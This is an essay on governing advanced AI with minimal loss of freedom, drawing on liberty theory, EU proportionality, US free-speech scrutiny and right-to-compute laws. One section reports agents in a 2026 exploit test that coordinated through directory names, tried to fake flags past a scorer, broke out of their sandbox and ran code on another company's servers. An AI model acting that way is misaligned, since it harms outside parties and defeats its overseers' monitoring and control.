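# Governing advanced AI with the least loss of individual freedom

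## The risks of advanced AI and the freedoms at stake

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and technical controls with which governments and firms try to guide how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of it deals with familiar problems such as fraud or faulty products, but a smaller part deals with catastrophes, such as an attack on a power grid or a new biological weapon. That part raises an old political problem, because several of the obvious ways to prevent a catastrophe would restrict what ordinary people may compute, ask, publish or keep private. How much restriction is necessary depends on what the risks are, where they arise, and what people lose when a rule applies to them.

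Advanced AI here means frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a network and adjusting its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators favor it as a measure because training a leading model requires a great deal of it. It is becoming a worse measure, however, because developers now gain much of their improvement from computing power used when a model answers, which training compute does not include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and finds that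 training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Using a finished model is cheap by comparison, and almost a billion people do it.

Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model. Publication helps researchers and firms that could never afford to train such a model themselves, but it cannot be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, and rates filtering dangerous material out of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove.

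### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. There is solid evidence of misuse in cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

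The evidence is thinner for biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, which is weaker than finding that they do. Nobody knows how much the need for materials still holds novices back. Even so, experts have grown more worried. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 international consensus statement warning that frontier models are lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

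Loss of control here means harm that an AI system causes by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase only for more extreme scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that is capable of undermining control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems could not yet pose this risk.

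In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself with software tools. OpenAI was running thousands of them through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these began leaving messages for one another in the directory names of a shared package server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

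Within hours the agents had worked out how to fabricate the flags. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject flags not captured in the intended way, so they set out mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, they reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the package server and found 14 exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, and some carried on after noting in their reasoning that the attack was probably out of bounds. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never ran the check they were trying to get around. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging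 Face had made it public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledges that no human directed the agents' actions.

This was loss of control in the broad sense but not the narrow one, because OpenAI could still stop the runs and quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible. Experts had earlier judged that behaviour of this kind had appeared only in rudimentary form and in laboratories, where it usually failed or someone noticed, and part of that judgement is now out of date. The independent evidence is limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact their text. However, their findings and OpenAI's own account agree on the main facts.

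The attack matters for the question of freedom because no OpenAI customer took part in it, so no amount of monitoring customers would have caught it. A monitoring tool inside the company did raise an alarm on 27 June about earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

### Where governance can act

A rule can apply at several points between the making of a chip and a harmful act, and where it applies makes an enormous difference to how many people it affects.

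| Point | What a rule might require | Whom it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Controls on the sale or export of specialised AI processors | Manufacturers and bulk buyers; far more people if the rule extends to graphics cards in home computers |
| Data centres | Records of large customers, reports of very large training runs | Operators, and organisations that rent computing power in bulk |
| Developers | Testing, security, incident reports | A few firms; 12 published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 |
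| Release of a model | Tests before release, or limits on publishing weights | One developer at the time of the decision, then everybody who would have run or altered the model |
| Users | Identity checks, monitoring of conversations, refusal of some requests | Almost a billion people |
| Potential targets | Repair of software flaws, stronger infrastructure | Hospitals, utilities and similar bodies, and their customers mainly through prices |

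Rules near the top of the table affect few people because training a frontier model is so expensive. They are also imprecise, because a cancer laboratory and an attacker could use the same chip or training run, and a regulator can't tell them apart from the hardware alone. A person's chatbot messages reveal much more about their intentions, so a regulator who wants precision tends to focus on users, who are the largest group and whose information is the most private.

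Once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, controls on that developer come too late. The remaining options are to control the people who run the model or protect the things they might attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for broader resilience in society because prevention alone is not enough after publication. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects that without intervention the risks of today's frontier models will eventually come from open models on consumer hardware. He gives no date, and the forecast depends on how quickly hardware and training methods improve. If he is right, permissive rules on release today could lead to pressure for intrusive rules on users later, a problem for anyone who favours open weights on grounds of liberty.

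### Which freedoms, and whose

Privacy is control over who knows what about one's life. With AI, this mainly means control over the contents of conversations, which may include a medical worry or a draft resignation letter. Freedom of expression and inquiry covers asking and reading as well as publishing, and a researcher may claim that it also protects posting a model's weights. Access to computing means being able to own or rent a machine and run what one likes on it. This is the least familiar of these freedoms and perhaps the easiest to lose unnoticed, since most people have never had to ask permission. The freedom to do research and to trade includes studying a dangerous model to make it safer, or building a small business on another company's model.

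Firms invoke all of these. But a company that resists an inspection is usually protecting a commercial interest, such as a trade secret, and it has no private thoughts for an inspector to expose. Its claims matter because of the people who own it, work for it or buy from it. Inspecting a developer's security therefore restricts somebody's freedom, but differently and less than inspecting a citizen's messages does. The distinction is less clear for a lone programmer who sells an app from home, which is one reason rules written for giant companies do damage when they apply to everyone.

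A rule addressed to a firm can still restrict its users. It avoids this if the firm can comply without learning anything new about its customers or changing what they can do. After the July break-in, OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its sandboxes, tighter limits on its agents' internet access, closer control of model weights and more monitoring of the agents' reasoning. These measures all operate inside the company. The release of Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, involved a measure that affects users directly. According to Leicht, the US administration accepted the release only after Anthropic had demonstrated its classifiers, programs that screen requests so that the model refuses dangerous ones. Formally, only Anthropic had to satisfy the administration, but the classifiers screen every customer's requests, and a toxicologist with a legitimate question may get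 a refusal that no law required and no court will review.

Rules on developers can also burden the people who use their models. If a rule makes publishing a model's weights too risky for its developer, hobbyists who would have run the model lose that option, even though the rule never mentions them.

### Freedom as non-interference and as non-domination

Whether a person has lost freedom in such cases depends on what freedom is, and political philosophers give two relevant answers. Isaiah Berlin gave the first in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. People are free in what he called the negative sense to the extent that others do not interfere with what they could otherwise do. Interference is any act that prevents, penalises or burdens a choice. Berlin compared choices to doors. In a passage quoted by Pettit (2009) in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, he said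 that freedom depends on how many doors are open, what lies behind them and "how open they are".

Berlin contrasted this with positive liberty, or self-mastery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes as going through the right doors for the right reasons. Some writers want AI policy to promote positive liberty too. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), for example, makes human flourishing the goal and asks for public investment to support it. This argument concerns what governments should provide, while the unresolved disagreement about what they should refrain from doing is between Berlin and Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton.

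Pettit thinks Berlin's account of freedom doesn't go far enough. Pettit's *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011) starts from Thomas Hobbes, for whom a man is free if nothing hinders him from doing what he has a will to do. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. Berlin found this absurd and concluded that the doors a person does not want to use must be open too. Pettit argues that if open doors were enough, a person at the mercy of a powerful doorkeeper could become free by charming him into leaving them open. He finds this just as absurd and concludes that freedom also requires that there be no such doorkeeper. Domination, in his sense, is subjection to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it ever does. *Freedom*, an essay on Pettit from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a wife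 who may act only with her husband's permission. On Pettit's view she is unfree even though her husband has no wish to refuse her anything.

Jonah Goldwater replies that Berlin's concept is sufficient by itself, because the supposed cases of domination without interference do involve interference. Pettit also holds that people can remain free under a law that interferes with them, provided it does not dominate them. Goldwater thinks such a law does reduce freedom, but is worth having when it protects people from greater interference by someone else.

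Suppose a researcher needs a licence to rent a large cluster of chips, and the licensing office has never refused one. On Berlin's account, the researcher loses a small but real amount of freedom, because she must fill in a form, wait, and face a penalty if she goes ahead without asking. A shorter form would remove most of that loss. Pettit would look instead at the office's power to refuse her in future. If an official may refuse for any reason, she has a motive to choose inoffensive topics and stay on good terms with the office. A statute that lists the conditions and requires the office to license everyone who meets them, enforced by a court, would remove most of that power, even if the form stayed the same length.

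Berlin would find it harder to say that chat logs reduce freedom when a company stores them and nobody reads them, because no one has blocked or punished a question. The logs may have a chilling effect, where people give up lawful conduct because they fear being watched or punished. A woman might decide not to ask about abortion, or a student about explosives. Berlin can count this as a loss of freedom, because fear makes an option less open, but it happens only if people know about the logs and worry about them. If they don't know, they lose no freedom on his account. Pettit would still object just as strongly, because the company can read the logs whenever it likes and a government may be able to demand them. A follower of Goldwater could answer that a stored log creates a risk of later interference, and that the size of the risk is what matters. When that risk is very small, Goldwater's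 objection nearly disappears, but Pettit's remains. Neither side can assume that the logs will stay unread, because an intruder could read them even if the company keeps its promise not to. The agents of July 2026 gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

The last case is the "voluntary" agreement. If an official tells a company to sign or lose its government contracts, the threat penalises refusal, so it is interference on any account of freedom, even if the agreement is called voluntary. The pressure is usually less explicit. Leicht describes a pattern in the United States in which the administration, with no law behind it, lets developers know that it would like to be involved in security decisions. The developers comply, partly because they fear what it might do otherwise and partly because their own products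 alarm them. On Berlin's account, it is unclear whether the company has lost any freedom, because there is no identifiable threat and the company may sincerely agree. On Pettit's account, the company is clearly less free even if it sincerely agrees, because the administration could hurt it at will. Users are in a worse position if the agreement commits the company to screen or record their conversations, because they never signed it and may have no statute to challenge.

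Interference is the better measure of how a rule burdens people day to day, because forms, refusals and delays can be counted. But it misses powers that a rule makes available but that no one is using. These unused powers matter more with AI than with most technologies, because the records are so detailed and software can search them at almost no cost.

### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Both accounts also give a reason not to leave AI ungoverned. A successful attack on a hospital network takes options away from its patients, and a pandemic takes them away from nearly everyone, permanently for those who die. Someone who values freedom for its own sake therefore has a reason to prevent catastrophes that does not depend on trading freedom against safety.

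Companies can dominate people too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. A developer that can alter or withdraw one of these models at will is a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense, and so is a firm that decides by itself how much danger to impose on strangers. For example, OpenAI's choices about how to isolate its agents affected Hugging Face's security, and Hugging Face had no say in them.

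In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy who describes himself as in most ways a libertarian, opposes almost all AI regulation but supports rules against catastrophic misuse. One reason is that he considers national defence a core purpose of any state. He also argues that once AI models can serve as weapons, the security services will try to control them and keep them from the public, and that a state monopoly on advanced AI would be an unprecedented instrument of tyranny. He therefore thinks people who distrust the state should help define a narrow role for it before that happens. A reader who agreed with Ball worried that an expected White House order on reviewing models before release could become full regulatory control under a later administration. Ball's argument is strongest if the state will step in whatever its critics do, as Leicht also expects, and weaker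 if early rules give officials powers they could not otherwise have obtained. The argument also covers only harm from human misuse, so it leaves out cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which had no malicious person behind it.

The harms of inaction do not by themselves justify any particular restriction. The losses from a rule about users are nearly certain and fall on a great many people, while the loss from a catastrophe is uncertain but could be total. A rule deserves credit only for the part of that danger it removes, which is difficult to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

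## Tests for whether a restriction is justified

Philosophers and judges have developed several tests for deciding whether the harm a restriction prevents justifies the loss of freedom. Most come from ordinary cases, such as a riot or a dangerous product, where people know roughly how likely the harm is. The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is harder to judge because there are no past cases.

### The harm principle

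In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for the person's own good. This harm principle excludes some AI rules, such as a ban on adults using chatbots based on the belief that chatbots make people lazy. But nearly all rules against catastrophes pass this test, because they aim to prevent harm to others.

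Mill allowed society to restrict an act that creates a "definite risk of damage" to others, but he didn't explain how large the risk has to be. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone will use them to kill ten million people. That is ten deaths on average, which sounds like a strong reason to stop her, even though publication would almost certainly hurt nobody. If any chance of harm justifies force, the state may forbid almost anything, including chemistry textbooks, but if only likely harm does, the state must permit the publication however many people might die.

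Mill came closest to this problem when he discussed poisons. He noted that a ban would stop murderers but also everyone with an innocent use for a poison. He preferred requiring sellers to record each buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. He thus accepted for some dangerous goods what regulators now call a know-your-customer rule, a duty to identify customers and keep records of them. But a record of a person's chatbot use could reveal most of what she worries about, whereas a poison register revealed only that she had bought poison. Mill also warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them. He thought that harm to others makes interference permissible but not always right, which leaves open how much restriction a given danger justifies.

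### Balancing liberty against security

In *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, Macdonald criticises the usual claim by politicians that a government has to strike a balance between liberty and security. He finds two ideas in this phrase and thinks both are flawed. The first is that liberty and security trade off, so that more of either means less of the other. The second is that a government weighs the claims of each, as if on a set of scales. The trade-off idea is wrong for some AI rules. When OpenAI isolates its test agents better, for example, other companies become safer and no user loses any freedom.

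The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known attack on the image of balancing liberty against safety in a 2003 article about American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His most important objection is that the loss of liberty is unevenly distributed. Most Americans gave up very little, while Muslim and Arab immigrants risked detention, although people talk as if everyone trades a little liberty for a little safety. When one group loses liberty so that another can be safer, it isn't enough to show that the total gain exceeds the total loss, because those who lose liberty may reasonably ask why it should be them.

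AI rules can also burden some people more than others. Showing identification to use a chatbot would take most people a few minutes, but it could endanger a political exile. Classifiers burden a toxicologist far more than most other users.

Waldron also objected that rights are supposed to hold firm under pressure, so they shouldn't shrink whenever a danger grows. He argued that reducing liberty gives the government more power, and that people need security against their government as well as against terrorists. Finally, he warned that frightened people may accept a restriction because seeing something done comforts them, so someone has to check whether it would prevent any attacks.

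*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* acknowledges that Waldron did not claim these objections were conclusive, then makes a different argument against balancing. It argues that people form a state for the sake of safety, and that safety is a prerequisite of liberty, so there is nothing to balance. Waldron returned to this idea in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), where he considers whether anyone can enjoy any right without security. The argument is convincing for a danger like human extinction, since dead people have no liberties, but much less convincing for small improvements in safety. People exercise their rights in cities with some crime, and halving the crime rate doesn't give them rights they previously lacked.

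### Proportionality

European courts use a more structured test called proportionality. Article 52 of the *EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* requires any limit on a Charter right to have a basis in law and respect the essence of that right. The limit must also be necessary and genuinely serve either a general interest that the EU recognises or the rights of other people.

Judges usually divide the proportionality test into four steps: legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. Suppose the EU ordered chatbot providers to store every conversation for five years to help police catch people planning biological attacks. Preventing mass murder is a legitimate aim. For suitability, a court would ask whether the rule contributes to that aim at all. An attacker could avoid the rule by running an open-weight model at home, but some attackers are careless, so it would probably pass this step.

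At the necessity step, the court would look for a measure that restricts people less and works equally well. For example, providers might store only the conversations that a classifier flags as dangerous. If the police would catch just as many attackers this way, the five-year rule fails. Otherwise, the court moves on to the balance step and decides whether the gain in safety is worth the loss of privacy. Courts have the least guidance at this step, and all of Waldron's objections apply to it.

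*Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Lenaerts, 2012) discusses the essence of a right separately from proportionality. The difference matters because a measure that destroys the essence of a right is unlawful however useful it is. In 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving the authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Under that ruling, letting officials read everybody's stored chatbot conversations would probably fail before a court considered proportionality.

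The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, applies similar tests from international human rights law to AI. Its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* warns that controlling what goes into a model to limit what comes out is likely to have disproportionate effects. The coalition thinks rules on outputs can be narrower, provided they cover only illegal content. But the most durable safeguard for open-weight models is filtering their training data, which takes information away from every user, so a regulator who wanted the narrower rule would have to accept a weaker safeguard.

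### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

American courts choose a level of scrutiny according to which right a law restricts and how, rather than applying a general proportionality test. For ordinary economic regulation, a court asks only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason, and the government nearly always wins. *The Right to Compute*, an essay arguing for stronger protection, predicts that courts in most states will treat AI laws this way, presuming without checking that the legislature studied the issue.

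Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, applies mainly to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, which in speech cases requires the law to be the least restrictive means of achieving its aim.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a limit on the volume of outdoor concerts. The Supreme Court also applied it in 2025 to a Texas law requiring age checks at pornographic websites. The government must have an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option. The same evidence can therefore justify a restriction under intermediate scrutiny but not under strict scrutiny.

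### Code, weights and outputs as speech

Many AI rules don't restrict speech. A duty to protect model weights from thieves, for example, would have to pass only the rational-reason test. Rules on publishing a model or on what it may output are harder cases, and the closest precedents come from 1990s disputes over encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government classed it as a munition and required an export licence. A federal trial judge and then a panel of appeal judges held that source code is speech, and the panel ruled in 1999 that the government could not make Bernstein ask permission before publishing his program. But the appeals court withdrew the panel's decision in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not a binding precedent.

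Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case, and in 2000 another appeals court ruled more cautiously. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that code also makes computers do things, and they indicated that intermediate scrutiny was the right test.

American courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. The argument in Junger fits weights badly, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code. But researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can study and improve them, which is a way of exchanging ideas. A court that accepted this would probably still follow the Junger ruling and apply intermediate scrutiny, since the danger comes from what the weights do when someone runs them. A rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models might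 then survive, but a licensing office with unlimited discretion probably would not.

The main case on outputs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that its chatbot's output was protected speech. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its chatbots to characters in video games. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts her scepticism with a ruling in which a Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

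Conway's order was narrower than many headlines implied. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", which left her free to change her mind. WUFT (2025) reports that she also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The family settled, and the judge dismissed the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, 2026), so no appeals court will rule on her order.

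Users' rights may matter more than the rights of the model or its developer. *The Listener's First Amendment* relies on Supreme Court cases in which listeners had their own claim even though the speaker's was doubtful. In one, Americans won the right to receive political mail from foreign governments. The essay concedes that a chatbot has no rights, and compares it to Blackie the Talking Cat, whose free-speech claim an appeals court refused to hear. But it argues that the First Amendment protects a person's right to read what the chatbot writes and decide whether to believe it.

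FIRE, a free-speech organisation, goes further by arguing that developers express themselves when they select training data, adjust a model or filter its answers. If courts agreed, a law requiring developers to remove information about pathogens from training data would restrict speech because of its content and face strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is certainly a compelling interest, but the government would find it harder to prove that no milder measure would work.

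FIRE's immediate target is a California law on chatbots for minors, whose main requirements take effect in July 2027. The law restricts "excessive praise or flattery" and by default limits minors to two hours a day. FIRE compares it to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The comparison is strong for the rule on praise, because officials would have to judge what the chatbot wrote. The time limit applies whatever the conversation is about, so a court might review it under intermediate scrutiny.

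Much of liability law also depends on whether free-speech law protects chatbot output. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* favours protection and predicts that it would defeat most injury claims unless the output met the demanding legal test for incitement to violence. Some things governments might do to AI companies and their customers, such as searching cloud data or ordering a company to write code, raise separate constitutional questions that free-speech law doesn't cover.

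### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want courts to apply a demanding test to computing rules, even those that don't restrict speech. Montana was the first state to pass such a law, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Under the Act, a restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest that the government cannot achieve through less restrictive means. MultiState, in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, describes this as strict scrutiny. The Act covers hardware, software, cryptography and machine learning, and it applies to permit and testing requirements as well as bans.

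Supporters see this mainly as shifting the burden of proof to the government. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute: "The government must justify restrictions, not the other way around." Zhukova (2025) objects in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* that the Act creates no oversight body or penalties, so people will have to settle its meaning through long lawsuits.

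Senator Daniel Zolnikov's bill, as first presented to the Montana Legislature, required an annual review of risks and a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Legislators removed both duties before passing the bill, though Zhukova and the Mackinac Center write that the Act includes them. The remaining duty is to write a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator of a power station, for example, can do after the AI system is running. Legislators also deleted words that limited compelling interests to public health or safety, so the government can now invoke other reasons too.

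The Act's protection may be weaker than it sounds. It covers only "lawful purposes", so a legislature that made a use of computers illegal could argue that the Act no longer protects that use. The Act also refers to restrictions that infringe rights to property and free expression, and a judge might conclude that it doesn't limit other restrictions. A later legislature can override the Act by passing another statute, and the Act has no effect on federal law. It is therefore likely to matter most when a city or a state agency restricts computing on its own initiative.

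Keith Ammon, who sponsored a similar bill in New Hampshire, defends the idea by analogy with free speech. In Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*, he compares the logic gates in a computer to the letters of the alphabet, which people may combine as they like unless the government has a compelling reason to stop them. But a computer can open a dam directly, whereas text can do so only if a reader acts on it. Speech also has special protection partly because majorities like to silence unpopular speakers, and it isn't obvious that data centre owners need the same protection.

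Montana's approach has not spread far. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, included a right-to-compute act in a toolkit for state lawmakers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). In New Hampshire, the House rejected a constitutional amendment *relating to the right to compute* (2025) in January 2026, but in March it passed the New Hampshire General Court's bill *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The Senate sent the bill for further study in May, and it did not become law, as Citizens Count confirms in *HB 1124 (2026)*. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) went to a House committee in January 2026 and had advanced no further by mid-June, according to LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026).

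Ohio's bill is still pending, though its prospects look poor. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but in August the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full House. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but explicitly exempts the legislature. Henry (2026), in *Lame duck data center legislation?*, reports that all 18 Ohio communities that voted in November on whether to curb or ban data centres chose to do so. The bill would make such local bans harder to defend in court.

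### A worked comparison

Montana's standard, strict scrutiny and the necessity step all involve comparing a restriction with milder alternatives, but that comparison may settle little. Suppose a country with 50 million chatbot users faces a 1.0% risk each year of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people. Identifying every user would cut the risk to 0.60%, while imposing testing and security duties on the country's ten largest developers would cut it to 0.65%. On average, identification would save 400 lives a year and the duties would save 350.

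The duties restrict far fewer people than identification and achieve seven-eighths of its benefit. But because they are less effective, a court that applied the necessity step strictly could not reject identification as unnecessary, even if the difference were a thousandth of a percentage point. The case therefore depends entirely on the balancing step. Identification would save 50 more lives a year than the duties, but 50 million people would lose their anonymity, which is one life a year for every million people identified. Some people would think that worthwhile and others would find it outrageous, and the legal test doesn't determine who is right.

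Strict scrutiny has no separate balancing step, and American courts have also asked whether the milder alternative is at least as effective. In *Brown*, however, the Supreme Court denied that a government has a compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". A judge could reject an identification requirement on that ground. But *Brown* concerned children buying video games, and a judge may give small gains more weight when they would prevent deaths.

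The outcome also depends on which alternatives the court considers. Suppose the country combined the developer duties with better protection of hospitals and power grids, and this protection cut the remaining risk by a thirteenth, to 0.60%. The combination would then match identification, which would fail the necessity step. The government could reply that it wants identification as well as the duties. If each measure removed the same proportion of the risk whether or not the other was in place, the two together would cut it to 0.39%. Adding identification to the duties would then remove a further 0.26 percentage points, over five times the original difference of 0.05 between the two measures.

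Nobody can estimate such risks to within 0.05 percentage points. An error of a factor of ten is quite possible, and its effect depends on where it occurs.

| Error in the estimates | Risk with no rule | Users identified | Duties on developers | Extra lives saved per year by identification rather than duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 50 |
| All risks ten times lower | 0.10% | 0.060% | 0.065% | 5 |
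| All risks ten times higher | 10% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 500 |
| Identification ten times less effective | 1.0% | 0.96% | 0.65% | −310 |
| Duties ten times less effective | 1.0% | 0.60% | 0.965% | 365 |

If the error affects every risk equally, identification still saves more lives than the duties, but the advantage could be anywhere from 5 to 500 lives a year. If the error concerns how well one measure works, the duties could save more lives, for example because attackers buy stolen identities to get around identification. A court in this position doesn't know whether the duties, the milder measure, are less effective. The side with the burden of proof will therefore probably lose, whether the government has to show that the duties would work less well or the person challenging identification has to show that they would work equally well.

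### Acting before there is proof

Supporters of precaution would resolve the evidence dilemma by acting early, because no one can prove an unprecedented harm in advance. Governments applied this reasoning to the environment in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Courts sometimes accept similar reasoning. In a 2010 case about support for terrorist organisations, the US Supreme Court accepted the government's informed judgement without demanding hard proof.

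Uncertainty can also strengthen the case for acting. If the yearly risk in the example is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 3.7%, nearly four times the middle estimate. An official who ignores the 10% estimate because nobody has proved it leaves out most of the expected deaths.

American courts have tried multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, with bad results. In 1951, in *Dennis v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders by asking whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified restricting their speech. The party had no real prospect of overthrowing the government, but a revolution would have been so terrible that its low probability hardly counted in the leaders' favour. In 1969, the Court adopted a much stricter rule, under which a state may punish a speaker for advocating crime only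 if the speech is meant to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. That rule protects speakers well, but it would be useless against a model that someone might misuse two years after its release.

Precaution doesn't favour the harsher measure either. A register linking everyone's name to their chatbot account could help a future government find and persecute its opponents. That harm is also uncertain, potentially enormous and hard to reverse, so a consistent supporter of precaution has to count it too. In the example, precaution gives the country a good reason to act before it has proof, and the developer duties are already a way of doing so.

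Some gaps in the evidence are also much easier to excuse than others. No one can observe how often AI catastrophes happen, but a government can test fairly cheaply whether its identity checks work by hiring people to get around them. A legislature that wants to act early could ask for those test results first, and write the law to expire after a few years unless legislators renew it.

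## The argument that preventing catastrophe requires surveillance

Some people think that a society can survive the most dangerous technologies only by watching everybody. If they are right, a court that looks for a milder measure against these technologies won't find one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an article he published in 2019 while at Oxford.

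### A vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

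Bostrom's main example is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. A government that learned of the easy method might close every physics department to keep it secret, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work out the method. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that attackers would destroy many cities, and that governments would resort to paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

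Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or something equally bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

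The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely; many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves.

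He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate such a world.

| Vulnerability | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Watching people closely enough to intercept attackers |
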